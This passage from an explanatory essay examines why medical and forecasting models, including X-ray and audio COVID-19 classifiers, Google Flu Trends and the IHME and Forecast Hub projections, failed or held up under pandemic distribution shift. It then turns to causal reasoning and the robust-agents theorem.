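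The review by Wynants and colleagues covers models that use any kind of patient data. In April 2020 it included 47 diagnostic models, all at high or unclear risk of bias. The final version, which includes studies up to February 2021, lists 731 new models and validations of existing ones. Wynants and colleagues had stopped updating the diagnostic part because laboratory tests were widely available after the summer of 2020. Most of the 606 non-diagnostic entries tried to predict how ill patients would become. Of the 606, 545 were at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk.

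The most common fault was too little data, which affected 67% of the 606 entries. The median new model was based on 414 patients, and the median number of patients who had the predicted outcome, such as death, was 74. With so few cases, a flexible model can easily fit chance patterns. Only 26% of the entries included a calibration plot. Without one, a doctor could not check whether a predicted 30% risk of death meant that about 30 of 100 such patients died.

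### Detecting COVID-19 from sound

Other researchers tried to detect infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech, which anyone with a smartphone could make. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers that reported evidence that this could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. As part of the British government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 people with laboratory test results, of whom 23,514 were infected.

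In one study, the best classifier for detecting COVID-19 from audio had an AUC of 0.846 on a random held-out sample. However, many volunteers came from the national testing programme, where most people got tested because they had symptoms. Enrolment therefore depended on both symptoms and infection, which made the two more strongly correlated among participants (0.66) than in a population where 2% of people are infected (0.15). A classifier could do well in the study by detecting that someone sounded ill, whatever the cause.

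To remove this advantage, the researchers created a matched test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for each combination of age, gender and reported symptoms, so those characteristics no longer predicted infection. The AUC fell to 0.619, a loss of about two thirds of the classifier's lead over guessing. Training on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635. An exploratory analysis suggested that unrecorded differences, such as background noise or unreported symptoms, could explain much of the remaining lead.

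Matching tests whether infection has a sound of its own, but a health service would also want to know whether recordings add anything to a questionnaire. Coppock and colleagues assembled a test set that resembled the general public, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A model that used symptoms, age and gender had an AUC of 0.757, the audio classifier had 0.733, and a model that combined them had 0.787, so the recordings added a little. Whether that gain was worthwhile would depend on how common the infection was, how many people each case would infect and how much of a burden unnecessary isolation was. In an independent dataset, symptoms outperformed audio by a wider margin, 0.81 to 0.68.

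### Alerts and scores for hospital patients

The tools that hospitals already used had been trained and tested on ordinary patients, but the mix of patients changed during the pandemic. Wong and colleagues found that the share of inpatients who triggered a sepsis alert more than doubled in the American hospitals they studied, but they did not measure whether the alerts were correct.

NEWS2, a British early warning score that predates the pandemic, adds up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, consciousness and whether the patient needs extra oxygen. In the final review by Wynants and colleagues, all 22 external validations at low risk of bias came from a single study of 411 COVID-19 patients at one British centre, 180 of whom deteriorated. The models tested there had C indexes from 0.56 to 0.78. NEWS2 was one of the two best at predicting deterioration,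 alongside a model built for COVID-19 by adding age and laboratory results to NEWS2. Other studies of NEWS2 in COVID-19 patients reported values from 0.65 to 0.90, but the reviewers could not pool them because the studies used different outcomes and had weaknesses.

In that study, a score from before the pandemic did about as well as the best of the new models. This is probably because low oxygen and fast breathing are dangerous in many diseases, so they predict deterioration regardless of which disease a patient has. But one hospital is weak evidence for a general rule, and a C index of at most 0.78 means that many pairs of patients were ranked in the wrong order.

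Seven newly developed models were also at low risk of bias. Four, the QCovid models, estimate the risk of hospital admission or death from COVID-19 for members of the British public. Another, the PRIEST score, helps emergency departments decide which patients need urgent care. The remaining two predict deterioration in hospital. All seven separated high-risk from low-risk people well, but their calibration varied. QCovid, for example, underestimated the risk for high-risk people until researchers recalibrated it.

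A model's calibration can worsen while its ranking of patients stays accurate, because many changes affect everyone's risk in the same direction. Suppose a new treatment halves the risk of death for all patients. Someone with a predicted risk of 40% now has a real risk of 20%, and someone with a predicted risk of 10% has a real risk of 5%. The first patient is still in more danger than the second, so the AUC stays the same, but every prediction is twice as high as it should be. A hospital that admits anyone with a predicted risk above 15% would admit people whose real risk is only 8%. Wynants and colleagues expect new variants, vaccination and waning immunity to cause mainly this kind of error.

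### Was it the disease or the research?

Much of this record looks like ordinary bad research. Shortcuts such as surgical ink and chest tubes are unrelated to pandemics. Wynants and colleagues found that 151 of their 606 entries were at low risk of bias in everything except the statistical analysis, and they thought better statistics could have avoided those problems. On this view, the failures during COVID-19 came from careless work and are weak evidence about what correlational models can do in a new crisis.

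The best test of this idea comes from Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one X-ray model on COVIDx and another on a dataset of similar size from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. At Henry Ford, the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals during the same months, and everyone had a laboratory test within a week of the X-ray. The AUCs were:

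| Test images | Trained on COVIDx | Trained on Henry Ford data |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training source | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Valencia region | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Public collection from several institutions | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The disease was equally new for both models, but only the one with the badly assembled data performed much worse at new hospitals. This is strong evidence that study design caused most of the drop in the X-ray models, and that a correlational model can carry over to new hospitals even when the disease is new. The other model's AUC of 0.78 also seems more realistic than the accuracies of 0.88 to 0.99 reported in the X-ray papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. A model with an AUC of 0.78 is clearly no substitute for a laboratory test.

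The disease's novelty made the bad design hard to avoid. Archives from before the pandemic contained no COVID-19 images, so a model trained on negative images from such an archive could learn to tell old images from new. Ben Ahmed and colleagues point out that a radiologist could do the same by checking the year the X-ray was taken. The Henry Ford training data contain 8,733 positive images, about 21 times as many as the Cohen collection had when DeGrave and colleagues used it, but the hospitals took from March to October 2020 to collect the full dataset. Laboratory tests were widely available by then. An X-ray classifier would have been most useful in the spring, but at that point nobody had the data to build a reliable one.

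Coppock and colleagues' audio classifier did poorly after matching, apparently because the recordings contained little information about infection beyond the symptoms that people could report themselves. The high scores in earlier papers had hidden this. Lack of data does not explain the poor performance, since the study had tens of thousands of participants, a laboratory result for each and an analysis plan fixed in advance.

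The sepsis alerts are a different case because even a better original study could not have included patients with a disease that did not yet exist. Nor could the original studies of prognostic models have included the later changes in treatments, variants and immunity that made some of those models miscalibrated. Because conditions changed after these models were developed, the remedy is to update them with new outcomes, which takes time. Such cases are a small part of the published record, partly because most of the new models never got far enough to be exposed to such a change.

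### Shortcuts in newer imaging models

Researchers still find shortcuts in X-ray models. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) used images from 39 centres in seven countries to train models to recognise an X-ray's projection, the direction from which the machine took it. A model trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers removed the text printed on them. Models trained without the text did well, so the first model had relied on the text even though the anatomy was informative enough. The task was simple, and the researchers built the models for the experiment, not for use in hospitals. In the 2025 chest X-ray study by Salaudeen and colleagues, models that did better on familiar data did worse on most of the new images. This also suggests that the problem persists, although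 the cause of that result is less clear.

Selby and colleagues offer a tool that removes such text automatically. In their tests, it removed all the text from 88.5% of images and failed partly or wholly on 2.7%; the rest had no text to remove. Balancing a dataset by hand is difficult because the metadata stored with each image is unreliable. The field meant to describe the projection did so for only 56.5% of images, and in 2.9% of those it would have led developers to label a side view as frontal.

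Another approach is to penalise the model during training for using features that reveal which collection an image came from. Trivedi and colleagues found that this raised the AUC on images from Chinese hospitals by up to 0.13. DeGrave and colleagues had already identified a limit of this method. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, a feature that reveals the diagnosis also reveals the source, so the penalty discourages the model from using real signs of disease. COVIDx came close to this, with only 28 negative images from the collections that supplied the positives.

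Zhang and colleagues looked for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. They took X-rays of healthy lungs, artificially changed the sharpness or contrast of half of them, and trained networks to tell the two halves apart. Since all the lungs were healthy, the networks could learn only about image quality. On COVIDx, they separated the COVID-19 images from the others with AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three datasets assembled by medical professionals, they did little or no better than guessing. This method finds only the shortcuts that researchers think to test for.

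The same check exposed a problem with computer-generated X-rays. They looked realistic, but the contrast network could separate them from real X-rays almost perfectly. If developers used them to make up for a shortage of positive cases in the next outbreak, a model could again learn to recognise where its images came from.

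## How accurate were pandemic forecasts, and what limited them?

Forecasters learn whether they were right sooner than developers of X-ray classifiers do, because the outcomes they predict are known within days or weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers archived millions of forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. The best forecasts of deaths were clearly better than assuming no change, even four weeks ahead. Forecasts of cases were much weaker. Both did badly when governments most needed them, while the epidemic was growing or shrinking quickly.

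### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google began estimating influenza levels in the United States from people's search queries. The official measure, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), is the share of doctor's visits that are for flu-like illness. It took one to two weeks to appear, while Google's estimate took about a day. According to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013), Google's engineers compared each of the 50 million most common queries with the official figures for 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that matched best. With so many candidates and only four winters of data, a query could match just because it was also more common in winter.

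Google's estimates fitted the national figures closely in the years used to build the model (R² of 0.91) and less well afterwards (0.64). For New York, R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03. In spring 2009 a new strain, H1N1, caused a pandemic outside the usual flu season. Olson and colleagues found that Google's estimates showed only 3% of the rise in flu-like illness above its normal level for the time of year. The two national series still had an R² of 0.91 during this wave, because they rose and fell together and correlation ignores differences in scale.

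Google rebuilt the model using data from the first 20 weeks of the pandemic. In the winter of 2012–13, the new version estimated the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, while the official figure was 6.1%. Olson and colleagues suggest that people had changed how they searched, and that the later epidemics differed from the earlier ones in season, location and the ages of those affected. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes part of the change in searches to Google's changes to its product. If a search engine starts suggesting flu-related queries to anyone who types "fever", those queries become more common even if flu does not. This is a concept shift because the same number of searches now corresponds to less illness.

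Google closed Flu Trends in 2015, but Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that its reputation is worse than it deserves. They compared Google's estimates and the CDC's first weekly figures, which are also incomplete, with the final figures. Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures when 2012–13 was excluded, and 33 times as large in 2012–13. They then corrected each estimate with a model trained on recent official figures and Google's recent estimates. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, making the estimates more accurate than the CDC's first figures. The searches still contained useful information, but Google's model needed continual recalibration against doctors' reports.

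### The IHME model

On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital demand for every American state. White House officials cited them within days. Most epidemic models calculate how infection spreads from person to person. IHME instead fitted a curve to the number of deaths, as Aravkin (2020), who worked on the model, explains. The curve for daily deaths was a bell:

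deaths on day t = h × e^(−(t − b)² / 2w²)

Here h is the number of deaths on the peak day, b is the date of the peak and w sets the width of the bell. These values were hard to estimate for a state with few deaths so far, so a statistical model linked the locations and used data from places further into their epidemics to improve the forecasts for the rest. In late March, Wuhan, China, was the only one of these places whose first wave had ended. The date of the peak also depended on social distancing. IHME assumed that existing restrictions would stay in force and that states would adopt the remaining ones within 21 days.

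The bell shape made a fast decline inevitable, because a bell curve falls as quickly as it rises. After the peak, deaths also fall by a larger percentage each day. If restrictions instead hold the reproduction number constant and below 1, deaths eventually fall by about the same percentage every day. The table compares the two patterns for an epidemic that peaks at 800 deaths a day and has fallen to 485 ten days later.

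| Days after the peak | Bell curve | Constant percentage fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 10 | 485 | 485 |
| 20 | 108 | 294 |
| 30 | 9 | 178 |
| 40 | Fewer than 1 | 108 |

The two curves are the same height on day 10, but the bell-shaped curve implies about 10,000 deaths after the peak, while the one that falls at a constant rate implies about 16,000. Early data from a declining epidemic may not show which pattern it will follow.

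Aravkin acknowledges that many real peaks were lopsided or wider than a bell curve. The team therefore added together several bell curves with staggered peaks. This fitted the data better, but the sum still ends in an accelerating decline.

IHME first projected about 81,000 American deaths by August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. By 9 April it had cut this to about 60,400, partly because of new data from places past their peak, such as Spain and Italy, Live Science reported. That month it also projected that deaths in California would reach zero by 20 May, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*. Californians kept dying of COVID-19 after that date, and the national total passed 100,000 in late May. IHME substantially revised the model at the start of May, and its *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the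 United States* explains why the projection then more than doubled.

### Were IHME's intervals wide enough?

IHME published a 95% prediction interval with each forecast, a range that should contain the outcome 95% of the time. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's forecasts for the following day. On each day from 30 March to 2 April, between 51% and 76% of states reported death counts outside the interval, when about 5% should have. The errors changed direction from day to day, with most of the forecasts that missed being too high on 30 March and too low on 31 March.

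Irregular reporting probably explains some of this. Chin, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *A Case Study in Model Failure?*, compared five sources of daily death counts for New York State and found large disagreements. One source recorded a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction to earlier figures. But IHME was forecasting reported deaths, so its intervals should have allowed for such irregularities.

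In early April, IHME began basing the width of its intervals on the size of its past errors. The share of states whose death counts fell inside the next-day interval rose to between 74% and 100%. Marchant and colleagues found that this was because the intervals had become much wider, and that the central forecasts had not improved. The May revision narrowed the intervals again, and on 2 May only 45% of states had counts inside them.

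Chin and colleagues also tested three other models of deaths in New York, and only 10.2% of all the forecasts came within 10% of the figures the modellers had used for training. The 95% intervals from Los Alamos National Laboratory came closest to containing 95% of the actual figures, but its forecasts began on 16 April, after the state had made its main decisions. IHME's forecasts of intensive care use were worse. In late March it predicted far too many patients for 1 April, and even intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide did not contain the true number. From the third week of April its forecasts were too low, and late that month it predicted that no beds would be in use by mid-May.

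IHME's intensive care forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others. They are a fairer test of the model than daily deaths because IHME designed it to help hospitals prepare for a peak.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

In April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts in a common format. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Because teams submitted their forecasts in advance, they could not adjust them after seeing the outcome or publish only the good ones.

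The main measure of accuracy was the weighted interval score, which favours narrow intervals but penalises those that miss the outcome. For a single 95% interval, the score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an interval of 800 to 1,200 deaths and another gives 950 to 1,050. If 1,000 people die, the first scores 400 and the second scores 100. If 1,100 people die, the first still scores 400, but the second scores 100 + 40 × 50, or 2,100. The full measure combines the scores of several intervals with the error of the central forecast.

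*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models that had forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. One was a baseline whose central prediction was that next week's deaths would equal this week's. Eighteen of the other 27 had a better average score than the baseline. The best was an ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts and had 39% less error than the baseline. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Most of the individual models were overconfident, and three had 95% intervals that contained the outcome less than 35% of the time.

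Forecast errors grew with the horizon and were about 76% higher at four weeks than at one week. However, 19 models beat the baseline at four weeks and only 11 at one week, because the baseline assumes no change and that assumption also gets worse with time. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that horizon were 2.9 to 4 times those at one week. Most of that increase came from forecasts that were too low, so their models had not accounted enough for new waves.

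Allowing for new waves can improve forecasts. *Development of Accurate Long-lead COVID-19 Forecast* tested a method that added rules for the arrival of new variants, a seasonal pattern and a correction that stopped errors from growing too quickly. Together, these additions improved a standard forecast score by 85% for cases and 62% for deaths in ten states between July 2020 and December 2021. The combined figures do not show how much of the gain came from the variant rules.

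### Cases, turning points and Omicron

Forecasts of cases would have been more useful than forecasts of deaths, because people test positive weeks before they die, but cases were also harder to forecast. Someone forecasting deaths two weeks ahead can start from the number of people who have already tested positive, whereas cases had no equally clear early signal. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline for states. Case forecasts were less accurate for counties than for states, although county forecasts would have been more useful to local officials.

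Forecasts of both cases and deaths tended to be too low while the numbers were rising and too high while they were falling. A model that continues the recent trend makes this error at a turning point, because the cause of the turn, such as a new variant or a change in behaviour, has not yet affected the data. Only seven of the 28 models of deaths and three of the 26 models of cases included an explicit assumption that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

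During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals for cases. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline did better than most teams even though it predicted a flat line, because its intervals were wide enough to limit the penalty. The other models had more plausible central forecasts, but their intervals were too narrow.

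The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. The last published set had the ensemble's highest error yet, and in most places the true number of cases fell outside the 95% prediction interval at every horizon from one to four weeks. Most of the models' data came from earlier variants, and Omicron spread faster than those, partly because it could infect many people who were immune to them.

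*Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* also found that forecasts were notably worse in the early pandemic and the Omicron wave, and suggested that inconsistent reporting was partly responsible. However, when Lopez and colleagues excluded weeks with revised or unusual figures, their results barely changed, so reporting problems are unlikely to explain most of the failures at turning points.

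Cramer and colleagues warn against judging forecasters only by their performance during sudden surges. A model that predicted a surge every week would score very well on a test that included only surges, but it would be useless the rest of the time.

### Why ensembles did well

For much of the pandemic, the Hub's ensemble took the median of the submitted forecasts. If five models predict 700, 850, 900, 1,000 and 3,000 deaths, the median is 900, and it would still be 900 if the highest forecast were 30,000. One badly wrong model therefore has little effect on the ensemble's forecast. The ensemble gave the best forecast of deaths less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. A health agency that can't tell which model will do best next week has good reason to prefer the ensemble.

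The median cannot correct an error that most of the models share. If deaths in the example rise to 3,000, the ensemble still predicts 900, even though one of the five models predicted the rise correctly. Combining models therefore helped less at turning points. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

### Statistical, mechanistic and machine learning models

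Mechanistic models, whose equations describe how infection spreads, did not clearly beat models in the Hub that only extend patterns in the data, as they should have if reliance on correlation were the main weakness. The two best individual models of deaths, from the University of Massachusetts and the physicist Dean Karlen, were mechanistic and had 37% and 36% less error than the baseline. But Cramer and colleagues found both types among the top performers, and a deep learning model from Georgia Tech had 25% less error. For cases, the best entry combined three machine learning models.

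Influenza forecasts have a longer record. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of a CDC forecasting challenge between 2014 and 2025. No type of model was consistently best. In the first six seasons, when teams forecast flu-like illness, statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine learning ones. In the last four, when they forecast hospital admissions, there was no consistent difference between the types. The CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every season.

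Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, although the link was statistically significant in only four seasons. Experience may have helped them, or weaker teams may have been more likely to drop out.

These results are weak evidence about a new disease. Influenza returns almost every winter, so a statistical model can learn from many earlier seasons, and the transmission assumptions in a mechanistic model add less than they might in the first weeks of a new epidemic. The comparison is also between teams, which differ in data, skill and effort as well as in their equations.

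### Human judgement

People can use information that is missing from a model's data, such as news that schools will close next week. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, by Nikos Bosse and colleagues (2022), tested whether this helps by comparing the combined forecasts of researchers and volunteers, based on their own judgement, with an ensemble of models. The human forecasts were overconfident, but they did better than the models on cases and worse on deaths. A plausible reason for the difference is that future cases depend heavily on behaviour and policy, while future deaths follow recent cases after delays that a model can calculate.

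The most accurate case forecasts in the American Hub also involved judgement. They came from LNQ-ens1, which combined three machine learning models using weights its developers chose by hand every week. It was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at each of the national, state and county levels. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its performance was due to the hand-chosen weights, the component models or their data. Its developers stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record omits two of the hardest periods.

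### When a forecast changes the outcome

A public forecast can prompt a lockdown that keeps the forecast from coming true. As CSET points out, policy also affects how many tests are available and who gets one, so recorded cases can rise or fall without any change in infections.

Economists have studied a similar problem since at least 1976, when Robert Lucas published the Lucas critique. He argued that a relationship estimated under one policy partly reflects how people behave under that policy, so it may not hold under another. For example, past data might show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect higher inflation and set wages and prices accordingly, and the relationship may disappear.

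A correlation-based model can also mispredict the effect of a policy in an epidemic. Suppose that infections fell by 30% whenever travel fell by 20%, partly because some of the people who stayed at home were frightened and also wore masks and avoided their friends. If a government then cuts travel by 20% by closing railway lines, infections may fall much less, because the closures don't make people take those other precautions. A model trained on the earlier data would overestimate the benefit of the closures, however much of that data it had.

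Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose that a city would need 10,000 hospital beds if nobody took any precautions, and that for every two beds in the published forecast, people's precautions reduce the need by one:

beds needed = 10,000 − 0.5 × forecast

After a forecast of 10,000, people take precautions and the city needs only 5,000. If the forecaster then predicts 5,000 for the next identical wave, people take fewer precautions and the city needs 7,500. With repeated updates, the forecasts approach 6,667, the one forecast that comes true after people react to it. If people's response were more than twice as strong, each update would overshoot by more than the last and the forecasts would never settle. In a real epidemic, forecasters don't know how strongly people will respond,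 the response changes over time, and there is no second identical wave to learn from.

A forecast that turns out wrong can be more useful than one that comes true. The forecast of 10,000 was wrong by half, but it led to the fewest patients. Modellers can avoid this problem by publishing projections for several policies, such as one with a lockdown and one without. The Hub instead asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour. Cramer and colleagues note that, in practice, most teams' forecasts depended on assumptions about these changes, whether stated or not.

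Policy feedback cannot explain all the forecast errors, although it is a convenient excuse because nobody can observe what would have happened without the response. Deaths usually occur weeks after infection, so no reaction to IHME's forecasts could have changed the next day's deaths.

### Did forecasting fail?

In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, first published in 2020, John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner argued that epidemic forecasting had a poor record and that COVID-19 had made its failures more obvious. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, a lack of transparency and groupthink, among other causes. All three also helped test the New York models. That study concluded that policymakers should not receive a model's results until the model had passed real-time tests specified in advance, as in a clinical trial.

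The New York study also describes the harm that overestimates can do. On 25 March, state officials who expected to run out of beds issued a directive that led hospitals to discharge more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes. More than 5,800 people died in New York's nursing homes, but the study does not establish how many of these deaths the transfers caused. IHME's first forecasts appeared at about the same time as the directive, so they are unlikely to have caused it, although earlier projections by others may have.

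Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables* that pandemic sizes follow a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the total harm. They argued that a single best guess is therefore nearly meaningless, that its failure is not a reason to forgo precautions, and that governments should plan for the worst plausible outcomes.

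This is a good objection to judging models by how often they come within 10% of the truth, but it makes accurate intervals more important. If each missing ventilator does 19 times as much harm as each unused one, a planner should order enough to meet demand with a probability of 19/20, or 95%. That requires a good estimate of the top of the range, and IHME's early intervals were far too narrow to provide one. Ioannidis and colleagues also called for forecasts of the full range of outcomes, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than their titles suggest.

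The Hub did much of the real-time testing that the critics wanted. The ensemble's forecasts of deaths were consistently better than the baseline, which contradicts the claim that forecasting failed altogether, but the Hub's results support the critics on early warning. The Hub also started only in early April 2020, after most states had locked down, so its records cannot show that good forecasts were possible when governments made their first decisions.

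### Business models in 2020

The pandemic also disrupted models unrelated to disease. CSET reported that sudden changes in what people bought caused problems for online retailers' algorithms and affected models for managing stock and detecting fraud. For example, a shop's demand model might have learned that toilet paper sales hardly vary, which was no longer true in March 2020.

American Express had developed a fraud detection model that performed 30% better than its older ones, according to New America's *Algorithms Couldn't Predict How the Pandemic Would Affect Our Lives* (2022). In March 2020, its customers began making larger purchases and buying more online. Tests showed that the new model would have produced far too many fraud alerts, so the company delayed the launch by nearly a year.

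New America also cites a Bank of England survey in which more than a third of banks said their predictive models had become less accurate during the pandemic. Credit models are an obvious case. Someone who lost a job in 2020 might have kept up with loan payments because of government support, or stopped paying with the lender's permission, so unemployment and missed payments no longer implied the same risk of default. The survey relied on the banks' own reports, and the figure does not show how much accuracy the models lost.

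Retailers and card companies could retrain their models on a constant supply of new transactions, an advantage epidemic forecasters lacked. CSET considers machine learning best suited to such settings, where new data keep arriving and no single decision is critical. Greece's border agencies created similar conditions by using an algorithm to choose which travellers to test for COVID-19 and updating it as results came in. New America reports that the algorithm found infected people without symptoms far more effectively than random testing.

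## Does coping with new conditions require knowledge of causes and context?

Hospitals facing a new disease cannot retrain their models as quickly as retailers can. Some researchers therefore want models to rely on causes, which should keep predicting outcomes when other correlations change. Theory supports this idea for large shifts and for decisions that alter patients' treatment. But on the milder shifts in most benchmarks, models that use only causes have generally done worse than models that use every input.

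### The pneumonia model and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted risk factors. Another system, less accurate but easier to read, produced the surprising rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

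According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk, doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but they thought the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. The doctors said people with asthma probably also notice breathing problems earlier and get help sooner.

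Whether the rule is wrong depends on the question. Suppose that a hospital treats 1,000 asthmatic pneumonia patients in intensive care and 50 of them die, but that 250 would have died at home. A model trained on the hospital's records would give the same answer to two different questions:

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 1,000 such patients will die if the hospital treats them as before? | 50 | 50 |
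| How many will die if the hospital sends them home? | 50 | 250 |

An insurer that wants to predict deaths under current practice needs the first answer. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) called the model correct for that purpose but said it needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would withdraw the treatment that had made asthmatic patients' risk look low.

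The clinicians knew why these patients had survived. The dataset that Caruana and colleagues later reanalysed has 46 inputs, including medical history, laboratory results and X-ray findings, but none records whether a patient received intensive care.

The project's researchers knew several ways to correct the networks' predictions for asthma. They still chose logistic regression for use with patients, because they could not see what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk of death.

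### Why past records do not settle the effect of an intervention

Recording intensive care would not have solved the problem if every asthmatic patient had received it. Two explanations would then fit the hospital's records equally well. Intensive care may have cut these patients' risk of death from 25% to 5%, or their risk may have been 5% with or without it. More records of the same kind would not help decide between them, because none would show an asthmatic patient who went home. Doctors reject the second explanation because of what they know about asthma from outside these records.

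The same difficulty arises when every combination of values appears in the data. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 400 are infected and have lost their sense of smell, 400 have neither problem, 100 are only infected and 100 have only lost their sense of smell. Half the town is infected, compared with 80% of the people who cannot smell. The records would be the same whether losing one's sense of smell caused infection or infection caused the loss of smell. A chemical that removed everyone's sense of smell would raise the infection rate from 50% to 80% in the first case and leave it at 50% in the second.

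The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this point. It shows that even perfect knowledge of the distribution of past data is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) note in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* that neither more training data nor a better architecture removes this limit. Even knowing the effects of interventions is generally not enough to determine what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

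Investigators can overcome this limit with an experiment or an assumption. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the patients' condition no longer influences who gets it. But no hospital could ethically send asthmatic patients home at random. Investigators can instead assume that the records include every common cause of treatment and death, and compare treated and untreated patients who match on those causes. They cannot verify this assumption from the records.

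### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent with low regret under a large set of shifts in conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that chooses a decision based on observations, including a classifier. Its regret is the amount by which its average score falls short of the best possible one.

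The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's decisions. A simple case shows how. A doctor must decide whether to treat all the patients on a ward for an infection without testing them. Treating an infected patient gains 3 points, and treating an uninfected one loses 1. Suppose that a randomly chosen share p of the patients have drunk contaminated water, which causes infection with probability q, and that the rest have had a vaccine that prevents infection. The share infected is then p × q, and the average gain from treating is

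3pq − (1 − pq) = 4pq − 1

Treatment is worthwhile only if pq is more than 1/4. Suppose a doctor who always decides correctly hears descriptions of many such wards and begins to recommend treatment when p passes 0.5. Then q must be 0.5, so we can infer how dangerous the water is from the doctor's decisions, even though the doctor never stated it.

Richens and Everitt used combinations of interventions in a similar way to recover which variables affect which, and how strongly. This works for every variable that influences the agent's score, including those it does not observe. The recovered model is exact if the agent's decisions are always optimal. If regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make decisions with low regret.

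The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment and with random mixtures of them, far more than any hospital model faces. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal structure. The agent also knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to work out the shift itself needs at least as much knowledge. The result can fail for a few finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable affects the spread of the score but not its average.

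The original proof also requires that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This would exclude many of the most important decisions in an epidemic, such as lockdowns, which affect its course. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extended the result to agents whose actions change their environment.

The theorem does not cover some shifts. Richens and Everitt say that interventions do not naturally represent a change in the set of variables or in how people enter the data. A new virus arguably adds a variable, and the choice of whom to test changes who appears in the records. The theorem therefore applies less directly to the first weeks of a pandemic than the paper's title might suggest.

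The theorem also leaves open how an agent could acquire the causal model. If the training data do not determine the direction of a causal link, as with infection and smell, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every shift in those two variables. The theorem implies only that the agent's decisions carry the same information as a causal diagram, not that the agent contains anything like one.

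### Searching for relationships that stay the same

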